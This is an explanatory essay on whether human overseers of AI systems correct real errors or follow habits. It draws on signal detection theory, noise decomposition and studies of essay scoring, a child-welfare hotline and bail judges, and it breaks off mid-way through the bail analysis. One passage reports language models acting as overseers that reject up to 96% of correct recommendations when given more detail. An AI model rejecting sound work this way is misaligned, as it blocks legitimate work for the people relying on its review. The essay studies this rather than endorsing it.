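# Do human overseers correct AI errors or mostly express their own correction habits?

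## What counts as correcting an error, and what counts as a habit?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene to reduce the risk of harm. Judges do this with risk scores, doctors with computerized alerts, sales planners with demand forecasts and moderators with automated takedowns. Paid annotators do a version of it when they label a chatbot's answers for use in training. An overseer is anyone who reviews a model's output and may accept, change or reject it, or who labels outputs for training. A correction is any change an overseer makes to the output, whether or not the output was wrong. A correction to a recommendation is usually called an override.

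Massachusetts, for example, uses AI to score the essays in its school exams, known as MCAS, and human scorers then mark 10% of them to look for discrepancies. In July 2025, according to Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), an elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed that some scores did not match the essays and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, found two essays whose scores seemed to be off by one point and two points. She gave a six to a third essay, which had been scored zero out of seven. The state's testing contractor then investigated and had the affected essays rescored, about 1,400 out of 750,000.

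Institutions rely on people like that teacher because automated systems fail in ways their builders did not foresee, and because someone has to answer for the result. EU law is also starting to require human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, obliges providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively and override their output. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* applies this requirement from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, which the Commission says includes education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

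Changing the zero to a six clearly fixed a mistake. A one-point change is harder to interpret, because two competent teachers can differ by a point on the same essay, and a strict marker might take a point off most essays no matter who or what had scored them first. An overseer's corrections can therefore show error tracking, a correction habit, or both. Error tracking is the degree to which corrections occur where the model is wrong and move its output toward the truth. A correction habit is an overseer's stable tendency to correct often or rarely, in one direction, or on certain kinds of item, regardless of the model's error. A teacher who spots an absurd zero may also be a strict marker, so it makes sense to ask how much of each there is, and under which conditions.

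### Graders who went on grading

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) shows habit up close in a small study of exam marking. Twelve experienced graders, half from computer science and half from psychology, took part in workshops in groups of three. Each received a sample solution and printed answers, 41 for each of two exercises, with the points that OpenAI's o4-mini model had given. They had 20 minutes to check whether the AI had graded correctly, or under 15 seconds per answer.

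Most participants began by grading everything themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and later agreed that they could not check every answer. One psychologist knew the job was to oversee the AI, but the answers looked like an exam, and the psychologist said, "I reverted to old habits of grading exams". When the groups later designed their own interface, two left out the accept or reject decision for each test because they thought it would lead people to start marking again.

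This is a habit in how the graders work, and it doesn't mean their corrections ignored the AI's errors. Regrading an answer from scratch is quite a good way to find a wrong mark, if there is time. But when an overseer redoes the task, the correction is the difference between two graders' marks, so it reflects everything that makes graders differ, including strictness, taste and tiredness. Faas and colleagues studied how people approached and experienced the work, in one short session with graders who had hardly used such tools before. They did not measure how many AI mistakes the graders caught, so the workshops show how easily graders go back to their old task, but not how that affects accuracy.

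After giving up on checking every answer, the graders proposed to check only some, and they chose different ones. Some wanted the zeros and the full marks, where they expected the AI to do worst. Others wanted the students just short of a pass, or the answers that were easiest or most fun to read. One computer scientist looked at tests with full marks, where a correction can only lower the grade, and felt bad about taking points away. Another in the same group looked for students whom an AI error might fail. Given the same AI and the same answers, the first would lower grades and the second would raise them, simply because they chose different tests to check.

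### What else a correction can express

The grader who was looking out for failing students gave a reason: "Too many points do not hurt the student". This view of what grading is for differs from that of a marking scheme in which a point too many is as wrong as a point too few. Whether the grader's corrections count as errors, as a habit or as an improvement depends on which standard is correct. The grader is lenient by the university's scheme, but if that scheme is itself in dispute, no amount of data on corrections will settle the question.

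Overseers may also have private information, meaning relevant facts that the model lacks. Suppose a teacher knows that the scanner cut off the second page of an essay. The teacher is right to raise the score, although nothing in the file that the AI scored justifies it. An analyst who works only from that file will see no reason for the correction and may well attribute it to the teacher's habits. This is the most common way for a study to mistake good judgment for habit, or at least the one that overseers are quickest to point out. Studies need to address it in any field where overseers have such information.

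Other mistakes come from a shared bias, a tendency that most overseers have in common. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that a chatbot's answer was accurate. Ten overseers with this bias will make the same mistake, and averaging their judgments won't remove it, so agreement between overseers is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

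Finally, one person may judge the same item differently at different times, which psychologists call occasion noise. A grader may give the same essay a four on Monday morning and a five on Friday afternoon. This variation isn't a habit, because it has no stable direction, and it doesn't track error either. One correction by one person isn't enough to distinguish occasion noise from other influences on the correction. Separating them requires repeated judgments of the same items and a statistical model.

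### When a habit helps

Habits can still be useful. Suppose a diagnostic model reports 90% confidence in diagnoses that are right 70% of the time. A cautious reviewer who subtracts 20 percentage points from every figure will make the model's confidence match its accuracy without examining any of the cases. A habit of intervening readily can also be good policy where a missed error does far more harm than an unnecessary change.

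The cautious reviewer's corrections move the output toward the truth on average, which makes them look like responses to error, even though they don't pick out the cases where the model is wrong. The difference shows when the model changes. If the developer retrains it and cures the overconfidence, a reviewer who responds to error will stop subtracting, while one with a habit will continue and make accurate figures worse. Such a habit is useful only for one model or one kind of error, so an organization that relies on it needs to know that it is a habit.

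### Corrections that never happen

An overseer who changes nothing has still made many decisions. The best-known reason for making them badly is automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this as the tendency to trust an automated system's suggestions too much and without justification. The bias was known in aviation long before today's AI systems, and it is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names. Article 14 requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that awareness is enough, because the causes lie partly in the system's design and partly in the organization around it.

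Mitchell and colleagues add two related problems, anchoring and approval fatigue. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. Approval fatigue affects people who supervise AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves and ask for permission along the way. After enough requests, the person stops looking closely at what each one is for. Both produce a habit of accepting, which should be counted along with a habit of rejecting. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) states that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing.

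Still, a long run of acceptances does not prove automation bias. Accepting nearly everything is correct if the model is nearly always right. Overseers may also see an error and let it stand because they lack the time or courage to correct it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, draws on earlier research that treats telling good advice from bad and acting on the difference as separate abilities. When an overseer accepts an error, the log of decisions does not show which ability failed.

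The Massachusetts essays show how easily a missing correction can go unnoticed. If the 10% of essays that people also scored was a random sample, it would have contained about 140 of the 1,400 essays with faulty scores. Yet the state learned of the problem while districts were checking preliminary results, after a teacher who knew the children's writing spoke up.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) points out the irony that organizations often bring in AI to do better than fallible human experts, then appoint those same experts to oversee it. The research it reviews on whether this works is mixed. Overseers can miss the model's errors and add errors of their own.

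### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Counting a reviewer's corrections cannot establish whether they are fixing errors or following a habit. In a hypothetical example, a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and two reviewers each change 100 outputs. Reviewer A changes 80 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. Reviewer B changes 10% of outputs whether or not they are wrong, which alters 10 wrong ones and 90 right ones. If every change to a wrong output repairs it and every change to a right one spoils it, Reviewer A reduces the number of wrong outputs from 100 to 40, while Reviewer B increases it to 180.

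| | Wrong outputs changed (of 100) | Right outputs changed (of 900) | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |
| Reviewer A | 80 | 20 | 10% | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Reviewer B | 10 | 90 | 10% | 90 + 90 = 180 |

Both reviewers override 10% of the outputs and agree with the other 90%, but A removes more than half of the errors while B nearly doubles them. A manager who saw only the override rate or the agreement rate could not tell the two reviewers apart. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise advises auditors that a high correction rate is not in itself a sign of good oversight.

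The simplifying assumption favors A, because a reviewer can notice that an output is wrong and replace it with another wrong output. If only half of A's 80 changes to wrong outputs succeed, 80 errors remain instead of 40. The definition of error tracking therefore includes both where a reviewer makes corrections and in which direction they change the output.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's job as a problem in signal detection theory, the psychology of picking out a signal from noise. The theory has one measure for correcting errors and one for habit. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models acting as overseers, describes the first, sensitivity (*d′*), as how far apart flawed and sound work look to the overseer. The second, the criterion (*c*), is how much evidence of a problem the overseer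 needs before rejecting work. To calculate *d′*, one converts the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer changes and the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes to standard normal scores, then subtracts the second score from the first. For A the shares are 80% and 2.2%, which gives a *d′* of about 2.85. For B both shares are 10%, so *d′* is zero and B's changes carry no information about where the errors are.

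Even A's skill does not guarantee a benefit. Suppose the model improves until only 10 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, and A still changes 80% of wrong outputs and 2.2% of right ones. A now repairs 8 errors and creates 22, which leaves 24 errors where the model alone would have left 10. A's override rate has dropped from 10% to 3% because there are fewer errors to find, while B's is still 10%. The change in an overseer's override rate as the error rate changes is therefore far more useful for distinguishing correction from habit than the number of overrides.

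All of these calculations need a record of which outputs were wrong. The override log does not contain one, and evidence of reviewers' effort cannot replace it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising an AI agent on programming tasks, separately measures how carefully participants thought they had checked, what they visibly did to check, and whether they found and dealt with a defect the researchers had planted. Only the last measure can distinguish a reviewer like A from a diligent-looking reviewer like B.

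Outside the laboratory, the correct answer is often harder to establish. Laux and Ruschemeier note that for many overseen decisions it will be difficult, perhaps impossible, to say what the unbiased outcome would have been. Researchers therefore use substitutes for the correct answer, such as what happened later, the verdict of a panel of experts, or an error inserted on purpose. Each has a weakness (a panel, for example, may share the overseers' bias), and a claim that people do or do not correct errors can be no more reliable than the substitute used to test it.

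## How can corrections be split into model error, overseer and chance?

Suppose an analyst has an acceptable substitute for the correct answer and can work out how much each output should have changed. Call that needed change eⱼ for output j, and call the change that overseer i actually makes cᵢⱼ. If the AI gives an essay three points, the essay deserves five and a teacher raises it to four, then e is +2 and c is +1. A simple model of the teacher's correction is:

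cᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bᵢeⱼ + gᵢⱼ + noise

The constant tendency, aᵢ, is the average change overseer i makes to outputs that need none, so a strict marker has a negative aᵢ. The response to error, bᵢ, is how much the correction grows when the error grows by one point. It is 1 for someone who responds perfectly and 0 for someone whose corrections are unrelated to the error. The item reaction, gᵢⱼ, is overseer i's stable reaction to item j, such as a teacher's impatience with an essay about football. The last term is occasion noise.

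One correction can contain all of these. Suppose a strict teacher, with a = −1 and b = 0.5, grades an essay that needs four more points. On average, this teacher raises the score by one point (−1 + 0.5 × 4), or by only half a point if football lowers the score by another half. The score moves in the right direction because the teacher noticed the error, but it stays far too low, partly because the teacher is strict. The correction habit consists of a and g, while error tracking depends on b.

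Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made a similar division in their 2021 book on why professionals judge the same case differently. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which summarizes the division for cancer doctors, defines level noise as a consistent difference between judges, such as when one oncologist always draws larger tumor outlines than another. In the model, level noise is the spread of a across overseers. Pattern noise is inconsistency in how judges handle specific cases, and it covers g, differences in b and occasion noise. The two combine as system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

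The book uses "bias" only for the average error. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, uses "bias" for any error that a judge makes consistently and "noise" for error that varies from one judgment to the next. A marker's consistent strictness is therefore noise in the book's terms and bias in Arbuzov's, although both describe the same a.

### A worked example

To see how much each term contributes, assume that the terms vary independently of each other and that a, g and noise average zero. Assume also that the AI's scores are too high as often as too low, so that e averages zero. The variances of independent terms add up, which leaves only the variance of b × e to work out. Because e averages zero, this is the average of b² times the variance of e, and the average of b² equals the squared mean of b plus its variance. Writing b̄ for the mean response gives:

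Var(c) = b̄²Var(e) + Var(b)Var(e) + Var(a) + Var(g) + Var(noise)

Suppose Var(e) is 4, so a typical AI score is about two points off. Overseers' responses average 0.6, with a variance of 0.09. The other variances are 1 for the constant tendency, 0.5 for item reactions and 1 for noise.

| Source of variation in corrections | Calculation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error tracking | 0.6² × 4 | 1.44 | 33% |
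| Constant tendency | Var(a) | 1.00 | 23% |
| Differences in response | 0.09 × 4 | 0.36 | 8% |
| Item reactions | Var(g) | 0.50 | 12% |
| Noise | Var(noise) | 1.00 | 23% |
| Total | | 4.30 | 100% (before rounding) |

Error tracking is the largest source, and the average overseer removes 60% of each error. One might expect the scores to get much better. After review, though, the remaining error is e − c, or (1 − b)e − a − g − noise, and its mean square is:

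[(1 − 0.6)² + 0.09] × 4 + 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5

Without review, the mean squared error would be 4.0. The overseers' response to error reduces it by 3.0, but the changes they make for other reasons add 2.5, leaving 3.5. If the developer improves the AI until the variance of its errors, Var(e), falls below about 3.3, the same overseers will make its scores worse on average.

An organization that knew these figures could do better by applying only part of each correction. Moving every score by 56% of the change the overseer asked for would lower the mean squared error to about 2.7. Few organizations are likely to know their figures this well, though, and overseers may resent having their corrections shrunk.

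A response below 1 isn't necessarily a fault. An overseer who sees errors imprecisely should correct by less than the apparent error, because part of it is misreading. If the misreading has a variance of 2.67 and changes from one look to the next, the best possible response is 0.6, and the corrections will still contain noise with a variance of about 1. So an overseer with the average response and noise of this example may be doing as well as their view of the outputs allows. Imprecise perception doesn't justify the constant tendency or the item reactions, though they may be justified if they reflect private information.

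### When the overseer can only say yes or no

Many overrides are yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a moderator restores a post. Signal detection theory models such decisions by assuming that each output gives the overseer an impression of how wrong it is. These impressions have a higher average for wrong outputs than for right ones, with the same bell-shaped spread around each average. The overseer changes an output when the impression passes a threshold. Sensitivity (*d′*) is the distance between the two averages in units of that spread. It plays the role that b plays for corrections of varying size, and the threshold plays the role of a.

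Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the theory to job candidates who correct an AI's draft. With z(H) and z(F) as the standard normal scores for the shares of wrong and right outputs that a person changes, *d′* is z(H) − z(F), and the threshold has its own measure:

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A criterion of zero puts the threshold midway between the two averages, and a positive one means the person needs stronger evidence before changing anything. Reviewer A from the opening example had a sensitivity of 2.85 and has a criterion of 0.58. Reviewer B had a sensitivity of zero and has a criterion of 1.28, so B is more reluctant by this measure. They override equally often because far more of the wrong outputs exceed A's threshold.

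The theory also gives the best place for the threshold. An overseer should make a change when the impression is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where:

β* = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (value of leaving a right output alone + cost of spoiling it) ÷ (value of fixing a wrong one + cost of missing it)

With 10% of outputs wrong and equal stakes, β* is 9. A's threshold is about 5.3, so A intervenes slightly too readily, but raising the threshold to 9 would only cut the remaining errors from 40 to 38. The threshold matters much more with the improved model, which got only 10 outputs in 1,000 wrong before A's review raised the number to 24. β* is now 99, and about 7 errors would remain if A used that threshold. A was skilled enough to help even with the better model, and did harm only because A kept intervening as readily as before.

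Real overseers can be much less sensitive than A. In one condition of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two leading answers to each question. On 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the model got wrong, they rejected its suggestion 39% of the time when it was wrong and 23% when it was right. Counting each rejection as a correction gives a sensitivity of about 0.46. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they reached the right answer only 28.9% of the time. The questions were unusually hard for the model, and people would probably do better on easier ones.

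Low sensitivity may also have little to do with the overseer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between whether the overseer receives the cues to a problem and whether they can notice them. A doctor who sees a risk score without the lab results behind it can't be very sensitive to its errors.

#### Thresholds that move, and thresholds that depend on skill

*Beyond Accuracy* shows why it helps to measure both how many errors overseers catch and how many correct recommendations they reject. Five language models acted as overseers on 19 tasks, judging a correct recommendation and one with a planted error for each task. The researchers varied how detailed an account of its checking came with the recommendation. The overseers caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But each step up in detail raised the odds of rejecting a correct recommendation by about 44%, and the most susceptible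 overseer went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. That overseer would have seemed nearly perfect on a test that counted only caught errors. Peh and colleagues warn that such a test also rewards suspicion when the overseers are people.

The conclusion that only the threshold moved is less certain. When overseers catch almost everything, there are too few misses to estimate sensitivity well, so it could have fallen unnoticed. Small tests of people have a similar problem, because someone who catches five out of five errors has, by the formula, infinite sensitivity. Peh and colleagues use the usual remedy of adding half a catch and one error to the counts, which turns five out of five into 92%. Using more errors, and harder ones, would be a better remedy.

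Sensitivity and threshold are separate measures, but they needn't be independent. Researchers had usually attributed differences in doctors' diagnosis rates to preferences, meaning that some doctors are readier to diagnose. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, a study of pneumonia diagnoses by David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu, also allowed for differences in skill. SIEPR, the Stanford institute where two of the three are senior fellows, reports that in data on more than 4 million potential cases, skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. *The role of diagnostic skill*, published by Microeconomic Insights, explains that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than an unnecessary treatment, so the less skilled ones diagnose more patients to be safe.

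The formula for β* shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong and a missed error is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary change. A reviewer with A's sensitivity of 2.85 should then change about 21% of outputs, while one with a sensitivity of 1 should change about 65%. Both have the same aims and act sensibly, but a manager would probably say the second makes too many changes. An apparent habit of overriding may therefore be a reasonable response to not seeing errors clearly. This response also violates the worked example's assumption that a and b vary independently, so an analyst who suspects it needs to estimate the relationship between them too.

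### Measuring strictness when people see different items

Strictness is hard to measure if overseers see different outputs, because a low average score may come from a strict marker or from a pile of bad essays. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool for exams with several markers, separates the two. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, explain it with 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated on ten questions, from whether a comment was respectful to whether it called for genocide. For each pair of neighboring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the model is:

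log odds of the higher answer = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − rater's severity − threshold for that answer

All four terms are on one scale, so an analyst can compare them directly. A "severe" rater here is one who needs more convincing before calling a comment hateful, though some readers may think of a severe moderator as one who removes a lot. If a rater of average severity is equally likely to choose either of two answers, a rater whose severity is one unit higher chooses the more hateful answer 27% of the time. The same model can describe overseers if the analyst fits it to their overrides or to the scores they leave after review.

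The model is the right tool for estimating how strict each overseer is, after adjusting for the items that person received. The estimates depend on overseers having some items in common. The hate speech scale, for example, uses 70 reference comments with more than 200 annotations each. The model also assumes that raters differ in severity but respond to the comment itself in the same way, so everyone has the same b. Differences in how raters respond, and their reactions to particular items, are therefore included in the residual, which is the difference between the rating someone gave and the rating the model predicted.

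The residual can be worth studying. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and 17 language models. The people and the language models agreed moderately on which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.37), but much less on where the ratings departed furthest from the fitted model's predictions (0.15). Cong and colleagues caution that a large residual may reflect disagreement between raters, a poor fit or structure that the model leaves out, so it would be a mistake to read it as chance.

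The severity estimate also doesn't show who is right, because it compares raters with one another. If they all mistake sarcasm for hatred, the model will count that error as part of the comment's hatefulness.

### How many overseers and how many items?

Generalizability theory splits the variance of scores among sources such as the rater, the item and the day, then predicts how dependable the scores would be with more of each. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example with simulated data in which three human raters score the same 120 written requests. The variance is 0.87 for requests, 0.15 for rater severity and 0.39 for the combination of rater and request. If the scores only need to put the requests in order, severity doesn't matter, and one rater has a generalizability coefficient of 0.87 ÷ (0.87 + 0.39), or 0.69. Averaging three raters divides the 0.39 by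 three and raises the coefficient to 0.87. If the level of the score matters, as it does for a pass mark, severity also counts as error, and the figure for one rater drops to 0.62.

The same analysis can measure the overseers instead. In the worked example, each overseer's average correction over ten outputs can serve as an estimate of that person's constant tendency. The coefficient is 0.75 if each overseer gets a different random ten, and rises to 0.84 if they all get the same ten, because differences between the outputs no longer affect the comparison.

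A high reliability or agreement coefficient is not evidence that ratings are accurate. Kishore built a preference for long answers into the simulated AI ratings, and both the reliability figures and the agreement with human raters still looked good. The preference appeared only when Kishore compared the difference between AI and human scores with answer length. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found something similar when 12 language models marked real essays. Asking a model to mark an essay again made its average score more stable but no more accurate. The models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their severity differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000. People may differ less after training. On a second set of essays, two trained human markers differed in severity by about 1% of the score range.

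### What the data must contain

The overseers must either review the same outputs (a crossed design) or receive outputs at random. Otherwise the analyst can't distinguish a person who corrects a lot from a person who gets bad outputs. For example, a senior radiologist who takes the difficult scans will rightly override the AI more often than a junior colleague.

With a crossed design and some repeated items, an analyst can recover most of the worked example from three comparisons.

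| Corrections compared | Variance in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two overseers, same output | 1.44 | 0.33 |
| One overseer, two different outputs | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| One overseer, same output twice | 3.30 | 0.77 |

Two overseers who see the same output share only the output, while one overseer who sees two outputs brings the same constant tendency to both. When that person sees the same output again, everything recurs except the noise, so the noise is 4.30 − 3.30, or 1.00. Without the repeats, an odd correction could be either noise or that person's reaction to the particular output. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* used this kind of comparison and found that radiologists agreed with themselves more than with each other, so at least some of their disagreement came from stable personal differences rather than chance.

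Subtracting 1.44 and 1.00 from 3.30 leaves 0.86, which combines item reactions and differences in response. Only a measure of the error can split that into 0.50 and 0.36. Such a measure is even more necessary for interpreting the 1.44, because overseers who make the same changes to the same outputs may all be responding to error, or may all dislike blunt prose. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein consider it an advantage of noise that one can measure it without knowing the right answer, but error tracking can't be measured that way.

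Error must be measured independently of the corrections. If an organization treats the overseer's final version as the truth, the error e equals the correction c by definition, and every overseer has a perfect response of 1. This mistake is easy to make because the corrected version is often the only other version on file. A panel average that includes the overseer's own judgment has the same problem to a lesser degree.

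An independent but inaccurate measure of the truth has the opposite effect and is likely to make overseers look less responsive than they are. Suppose the expert scores in the worked example are off by random amounts with a variance of 1. The measured response then falls from 0.60 to 0.48, and the share of variation attributed to error tracking falls from 33% to 27%. The overseers haven't changed, but the analyst will mistake the difference for habit or chance.

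Private information has a similar effect if the analyst calculates the needed change only from what the model knew. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) suggests a fairer benchmark, which is the best decisions anyone could make using both the person's information and the AI's. It calls the person's shortfall from this benchmark a behavioral penalty. One source of the penalty is counting the same evidence twice, as when a doctor adds a test result to a risk score that already includes it. The benchmark is fairly easy to define, but to apply it the analyst has to know what the overseer knew. The nearest substitute is usually to judge the correction by what happened afterwards.

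Outcomes are often missing for some cases, and not at random. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu had true outcomes for only a selected part of their sample, so they relied on nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) avoids this problem by studying treatments that doctors must choose before the full test results arrive. The results become available whatever the doctor decided, so they can be used to check the decision.

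### Reading an intraclass correlation

Most studies of overseers have less data than this, and many summarize habit with an intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between people. In the worked example, it is 1.00 ÷ 4.30, or 23%. But researchers usually calculate it after accounting for measured factors. If the model's error is one of them, the 1.44 that comes from error tracking drops out of the total, and the intraclass correlation rises to 1.00 ÷ 2.86, or 35%, even though the people and their corrections are the same.

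A high intraclass correlation is therefore compatible with excellent oversight. Suppose an AI makes very large errors, with a variance of 100, and overseers' corrections match those errors except for small differences in strictness between overseers (a variance of 1) and a little noise (0.1). The AI's errors then account for 99% of the variation in corrections, and review cuts the mean squared error from 100 to 1.1. Yet the intraclass correlation after accounting for error is 1 ÷ 1.1, or 91%. This is the share of the remaining variation that comes from differences between overseers. It doesn't measure how large that remaining variation is or whether the corrections are wrong.

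Differences in skill can inflate the figure too. If the AI's scores are always about three points too low, overseers who respond more strongly to the error will raise scores more on average. With the earlier response variance of 0.09, this adds 3² × 0.09, or 0.81, to the variance between persons. An analyst who has not measured the AI's error will mistake this added variance for a difference in leniency.

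Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, show how much such a split can depend on the statistical model. They analyzed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts gave to biomedical papers on the website H1 Connect. In the simplest model, differences in experts' overall generosity explained 26% of the variance, and differences between papers 18%. When the model also let each expert give different weight to features such as novelty, the experts' share rose to 61%, most of it from these weights, while the share for papers and journals together fell to 7%. Shuffling the features among the ratings cut the share due to the weights from 49% to 0.6%, so the model's added flexibility alone doesn't explain their large share.

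The 61% is still hard to interpret as habit. The experts chose which papers to review, so one who reviews only outstanding work will look generous. The 193,128 papers had about 1.2 ratings each, which leaves few direct comparisons of two experts on one paper, although the weights mattered about as much when the researchers kept only papers with at least two ratings. The features also came from tags that the experts put on the papers. An expert who likes a paper may both tag it as a new finding and rate it highly, and shuffling would break that link just as it would break a real one. The study is good evidence that ratings depend heavily on who gives them, but it can't show how well the experts recognized good research, because no one knows what the correct ratings were.

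The same caution applies to the figure of 0.716 for physicians in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, a study of 66,049 alerts about urinary catheters. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the physicians were right to dismiss the alerts.

A low intraclass correlation also needs careful interpretation, because it doesn't measure habits that all overseers share. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) divided up the errors of expert human raters and found that most of the error came from the items and from particular combinations of item and observation, not from individual raters. The paper interprets this as the pattern expected from competent raters. But an error that all raters make on the same items adds nothing to the variance between raters. For example, if every overseer adds two points to every score, or approves everything without reading it, the intraclass correlation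 won't reflect the habit.

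## Do officials override an algorithm more often when it is wrong?

Public agencies rarely have an independent measure of their algorithms' errors. A child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania got one when a software fault showed its workers wrong risk scores, which researchers could later compare with the correct ones. In the bail court of a large American city, economists built a measure from how the court assigns cases to judges. By these measures, the hotline workers did well at overriding the algorithm when it was wrong, but most of the judges did badly.

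### The hotline fault

Call workers at Allegheny County's hotline hear allegations of child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or become the subject of another call. It turns these predictions into scores from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's score for removal is 18 or more, the tool flags the call, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation.

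*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports that the tool's live database queries sometimes returned a zero where the true value was something else. A family with a long history of contact with the authorities could therefore look like a family with none. Most scores shown to workers were still right or nearly right. The researchers compared the score a worker saw with the score the worker should have seen to check whether decisions followed the error. They left out calls that workers had to investigate by law.

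Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Neither reliance on the displayed score alone nor general caution can explain this gap, because the first would have made the two rates the same and the second would have raised both. The extra investigations also seem to have been justified. Among investigated families in this range, more than half of those with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. When a call should have carried a flag, workers were about as likely to investigate it however low the displayed score was, even if the score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

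Besides seeing the score, the workers had heard the caller and could open the county's own records, which contained hundreds of items and still showed the correct values. Many had learned to read those records before the tool existed. The tool displayed only the score, not the inputs used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have persuaded workers to trust that summary and stop checking the records.

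Workers could have produced this pattern without noticing that any score was wrong. Even a worker who never looked at the score would have investigated the underestimated calls more often, because those calls were more serious. The workers as a group did not ignore the tool. After it was introduced, they investigated 71% of the calls that the correct score would have flagged, up from 58%. But they may have corrected many errors without knowing it, by giving weight to what they heard and read, and that still counts as error tracking.

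#### How large was the effect?

The gap between 60% and 30% probably overstates how well workers corrected the fault, because the fault did not occur at random. A false zero can only change the score of a family that has something on record. In a 2022 follow-up with the same main title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared calls with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the type of allegation and the individual worker. Adjusting for the worker removes each worker's general readiness to investigate, which is the constant tendency in the variance model.

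The odds that workers would investigate were about 70% higher for underestimated calls than for correctly scored ones. If workers had only been correcting for the tool's error, the odds would have been the same. The underestimated families were apparently at greater risk than even the correct score suggested. Among calls that workers sent for investigation, the odds that the family would receive services or have an old case reopened were 2.8 times as high for underestimated calls as for correctly scored ones. So the workers were responding to real risk, including some that the tool would have missed even with perfect inputs.

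Evidence on scores that were too high is much weaker. Workers investigated 66% of all the calls that the tool flagged and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. Fogliato and colleagues had only 41 wrongly flagged calls in their sample, so this difference could easily be chance and is weak evidence that workers resisted the tool's errors. In their regression, workers seemed more likely to investigate a wrongly flagged call than a similar call without a flag, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the study's standard for statistical significance, but together they suggest that having to ask a supervisor made some workers go along with a mistake.

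Whether a family received services is also an imperfect measure of risk. Another official makes that decision, and only for calls that a worker chose to investigate, so nobody knows how many of the other families needed help.

### Judges and the people they detain

The decision under study determines which outcomes anyone can observe, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The problem is most severe in bail decisions. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, that person has no chance to miss a court date or commit a new offense, so no record can show whether the judge was right.

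Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to compare judges with an algorithm despite this. The figures here come from their 2023 working paper, which reports the same main results. It covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest, and recommended detaining about 16% of them. Judges released 54% of the people it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing, so they overrode 18% of its recommendations overall. The law allowed them to consider only these two risks.

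We can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume that all of these defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

To narrow this down, the economists used the fact that judges worked shifts. People arrested at the same time and place got one judge or another more or less by chance, so over many cases each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released over 95% of defendants, so the misconduct rate among the people they released must be close to what it would have been if everyone had been released. The economists plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants released, drew a straight line through the points and extended it to 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if all defendants were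 released.

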